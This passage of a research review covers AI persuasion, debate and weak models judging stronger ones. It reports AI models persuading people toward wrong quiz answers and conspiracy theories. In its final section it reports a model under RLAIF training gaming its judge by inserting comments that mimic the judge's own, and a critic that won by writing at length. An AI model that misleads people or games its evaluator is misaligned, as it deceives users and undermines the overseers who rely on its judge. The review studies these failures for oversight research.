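Few judges mentioned the manipulation. Of 194 written explanations from the altered debates, 13 referred to bias and 19 to some other flaw in the reasoning. When asked directly, 55% of judges who had read an altered debate said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the altered side. These judges chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), perhaps because they had recognized the manipulation, or because people tend to call the side they have rejected biased.

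Spotting the altered side didn't make judges more accurate (52% against 51%). That side was telling the truth about half the time, so a judge who penalizes jargon will sometimes penalize an honest advocate. Experience of debating or judging debates didn't reliably help either, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Judges who said they had relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of that gap came from the necklace story, where marks in a carpet pointed to the thief. In another story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, so telling judges to look for it may not help much.

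### Persuading people of things that aren't true

Other experiments have tested how well AI persuades people when it has no opponent. Those that use questions with known answers are the most useful for comparing true and false positions. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gave people ten two-choice quiz questions. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned more when they succeeded, and the quiz takers earned more for right answers. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions.

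| Persuader | Accuracy of people working alone | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70% | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 82% | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75% | 84% | 58% |

Claude was better than human persuaders at both helping and misleading people, and its lead was larger when it was misleading them. If persuaders had argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy would have stayed about where it started, at 70% with human persuaders and 69% with Claude. False arguments could change accuracy more than true ones, because most people would have been right without any help.

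The benefit of honest persuasion may be larger than the table suggests. When a persuader argues for the right answer, the share of people who follow the advice should equal the share who answer correctly. But in the paper, 89% followed Claude and 85% followed the humans, 6 to 7 points higher than the accuracy figures.

People became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. With each additional question, the share who accepted Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points, while the share who accepted its right answers did not clearly fall. Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust Claude after noticing that it had given a wrong answer. This resembles Goldman's advice to look at an expert's track record, but it depends on people knowing enough to spot at least one wrong answer.

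In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a harder kind of question. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to a fact-check. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the AI argued, on a 0-to-100 scale.

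| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

On average, arguments against the theories were not consistently more persuasive than arguments for them, unless the AI had to keep to accurate claims. They did more often change people's minds by a very large amount. With the first model, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while 7% moved that far towards one. A seventh model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it.

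Checking individual claims would catch only part of this. In the quarter of conversations where standard GPT-4o's claims were most accurate, it still raised belief in the theories by about 11 points. True statements can mislead by omission, and it may take an opponent to supply the missing facts, as in the story debates.

After people had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, a second AI conversation that corrected the false claims left them believing the theory less than they had at the start. This is encouraging for debate, but the researchers had also told people that the first AI had misled them. A juror hears two advocates accuse each other and has to work out which accusation is true.

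AI seems to persuade largely by making a lot of factual claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved political opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. These experiments can show whether the AI's claims were true, but not whether the positions it argued for were, because political questions mostly have no correct answer.

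The claims became less accurate as they became more numerous. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

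In a 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its replies arrived almost at once and averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

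If this applies to courts and debates, giving both sides equal space should remove much of the advantage, but it wouldn't help the audience spot lies. Whether listeners felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

About ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. This decline may matter for elections, but a jury usually decides soon after hearing the arguments.

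### Machine-written legal argument

Most comparisons of legal writing by AI and by lawyers measure which kind readers prefer. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed laypeople living in Britain advice on legal problems, such as a neighbour who seemed about to demolish a house without permission. When people didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on the AI's than on a lawyer's. A separate group did only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Willingness to act is close to what a persuasive advocate wants from a juror, but the ratings don't show whether the advice was right.

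In a blind study discussed in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, law professors preferred AI answers to those of other law professors. Professors are better placed than laypeople to notice a legal mistake, but their preference could also reflect the answers' clarity or thoroughness.

The results for drafting are more mixed. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators scored human-drafted consumer complaints just behind those of Claude 3, now an old model, for accuracy and completeness. They also praised the human drafts for framing the case well and anticipating the other side's defences. The appellate lawyer Myron Moskovitz, writing about newer systems in *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?* (2026), thinks AI briefs are well researched and logically organised but that experienced lawyers are still more persuasive.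 This is a practitioner's opinion, not a test result.

The most detailed comparison of courtroom advocacy is *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which AI models played the judge, the lawyers and the defendant in 20 criminal cases that real courts had already tried. Three raters with legal qualifications compared each simulated transcript with the real one, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI prosecutor and the AI defence lawyer overall in all 20 cases.

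The AI prosecutor was weakest at questioning the defendant lawfully. Raters thought it did this better than the real prosecutor in eight cases and worse in three, with nine ties. In one case it asked improper leading questions.

This contest was uneven because the raters compared model-written text with transcripts of people speaking in court. Real lawyers may also have good reasons to say little. In one case the defendant had confessed to possessing a gun and handed it in. In a brief statement, his real lawyer accepted the prosecution's proposed sentence and asked for probation, while the AI lawyer argued for a shorter sentence. Zhang, Li and colleagues treat the AI's fuller argument as better, but it might not have got the client a better result.

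The raters judged how well the participants did their jobs, not whether the verdicts were correct. In a separate test on 200 cases, the simulated judge's prison sentences differed from the real ones by 35% on average, compared with 41% when the model decided without a simulated hearing. This comparison measures agreement with real judges, who may have been wrong. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compared simulated judgments with real ones, using an AI model to score them.

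Even experts may disagree about which argument is more persuasive. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of AI-written arguments, and from each pair chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, but they disagreed about the other models. One put Gemini 3 Pro clearly last, while the other rated it about the same as two other models. Neither put GPT-4o last, although the paper's AI judges consistently rated it the least persuasive.

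## Weaker AI models as judges of stronger ones

Human judges are slow and expensive. Besides the 507 people in their experiments, Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges and collected more than 75,000 decisions from them. In such studies the judge is usually a weaker model than the advocates, to represent a person listening to an AI that knows more than they do.

Weaker models may also judge stronger ones in practice. Developers who train a new model need far more verdicts on its answers than people can supply, and an older model could supply them. The judge wouldn't need to behave like a person for this purpose.

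The difference between AI and human judges matters a lot if the results are supposed to be about people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied the relevant precedent and a legally irrelevant factor, how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The federal judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done. GPT-4o may be the better lawyer, but anyone using its decisions to predict how real judges react to a sympathetic defendant would have been wrong.

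### An early mixed result

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on nine sets of two-choice questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but debate didn't always beat having the judge answer alone. When the advocates could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge did better after debate than alone, though judges who read the text themselves did better still. Without hidden evidence, debate helped a little or not at all, and a judge that was the same model as the debaters did worse after a debate than on its own.

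Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen. That answer was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of question. The judges mostly accepted it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the consultant, the judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. People who read arguments for both sides before using an AI's advice faced a similar trade-off.

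### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, replaced the opponent with a critic. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The critic then accepted or rejected the solution and gave reasons. A weaker judge used the problem, the solution and the arguments to label the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

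They scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. For each label, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all 100 is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 140/170, or 0.82, for the label "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge that approves 60 of the correct solutions and 10 of the incorrect ones is 80% accurate, with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.67 and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

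The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the solution for itself, in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
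| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The third gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so its size is uncertain. The gains in the three successful pairings came mainly from judges approving fewer incorrect solutions.

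Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the criticism instead of summarising it. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either condition matters by itself. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds mathematics problems, describes the same split in terms of a minimum level of ability that the judge has to reach.

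The checking condition fits the evidence on people, who also did best when they could test an expert's reasons themselves. The judges in the unsuccessful pairings seem to have treated the critic's view as just one more opinion.

Letting the two sides answer each other had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases.

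This result supports independent criticism more strongly than it supports adversarial procedure. A critic that is free to agree is more like a court-appointed expert than a lawyer for the other side. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were also within three points of the critic's own, so simply accepting the critic's view would have worked about as well. A judge is useful when the critic might be lying, but nobody had told these critics to lie.

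### Telling a model what to believe

Carro and colleagues gave model judges the same kind of science questions as their human judges. In one version, the models just answered before and after a debate. In another, they were told to hold either the true or the false general belief about the subject. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate, no assigned belief | Accuracy before and after debate, assigned belief |
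|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90%* | 52% → 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60%* |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |

Three small open models all did worse without an assigned belief, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72% to 48%, was significant.

Debate could do little to improve the stronger models' accuracy, because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Assigning them beliefs was meant to fix this, but an assigned belief is a strange substitute for a person's conviction. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 judges assigned a false belief were right 8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges 20%, compared with 44% of the people who actually held one. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave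 them good enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may have been following the first instruction, so its answers are weak evidence of how stubborn people are.

### Panels of copies

Adding model judges helps less than adding people might, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of models was right 72.0% of the time on one set of language questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* beat its best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

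Discussion among judges can make them less accurate. Carro and colleagues built panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two assigned one belief and the third assigned the other. When the judges discussed the question after the debate, those in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, these rates were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Minority judges gave way whether they were right or wrong. Those who were right did so somewhat more often, but the difference could be due to chance.

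In panels of seven that mixed five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic descriptions in their instructions, so the benefit may not have come from mixing the models.

Human jurors differ from one another far more than copies of one model do, so the mixed panels are probably the better comparison. However, discussion didn't detectably help the human judges.

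### Looking for the point of dispute together

If a judge does best when there is something it can check, the advocates could try to find that thing instead of trying to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, designed a procedure for this, based partly on how human mediators work:

1. Two models answer a hard question independently. The procedure continues only if they disagree.
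2. Each model reads the other's reasoning, lists every specific point on which they conflict, and says who has the better argument on each.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree, or for at most five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads their final positions and decides.

One test question shows the sort of dispute this might isolate. A player must make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. One model answered 3 × 7 + 3, and the other answered (3 + 3/7) × 7. Both equal 24, but the first leaves out a 7, so a judge who is bad at puzzles can settle the dispute by counting the numbers.

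Averaged over 12 combinations of questions, advocates and judges, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% after a debate. But the better of the two advocates was right 64.6% of the time when it answered the same questions by itself, so an overseer who knew which model was stronger could have been right more often by accepting its answers.

In a second, more encouraging test, Jiang and colleagues removed questions until each advocate was right about half the time, so that always trusting one of them would give roughly 50% accuracy. On the remaining questions, the published figures average about 59% for the joint search and 42% for debate. The discussion did tend to move the advocates towards the truth.

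The judge had almost no influence on the outcome. The advocates agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge whose record Jiang and colleagues examined then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time, even when it was wrong. With one pair of advocates, the joint search beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but did about 3 points worse for the two stronger judges, which apparently benefited from debate.

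Jiang and colleagues assume that the advocates are honest, and say that a dishonest one would be a problem for debate too. It looks like a bigger problem for the joint search, because a liar can persuade the other advocate, and then the judge hears no objection. In a debate, the opponent keeps objecting until the end. Joint search may suit two experts who both want the right answer, but it suits trials poorly, because one side usually wants the court to get it wrong.

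### Training on the judge's verdicts

All these experiments used models as they were. If developers instead reward a model whenever a judge approves its answer, the model may learn to fool the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents this. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, meaning training on another model's verdicts.)

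In one experiment, a model was trained on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a fixed, weaker judge. Without an opponent, the model learned tricks such as adding comments written to look like the judge's own. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct.

In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The two-point gain from adding a critic is modest. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

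The critic also learned tricks. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and at first it often did, but by late in training it rarely conceded anything, much as partisan lawyers disclose little that hurts their client. Yet in early tests, setups that allowed a draw or used a critic that didn't learn worked no better than having no critic.

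Rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. Here they helped, but only when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. This may be because a judge needs the other side to answer a bluff only when it can't check the criticism for itself. If people are similar, rebuttals should matter most to a juror who can't follow the expert evidence. These experiments can't confirm that, and a model trained against human judges might learn to exploit quite different weaknesses.
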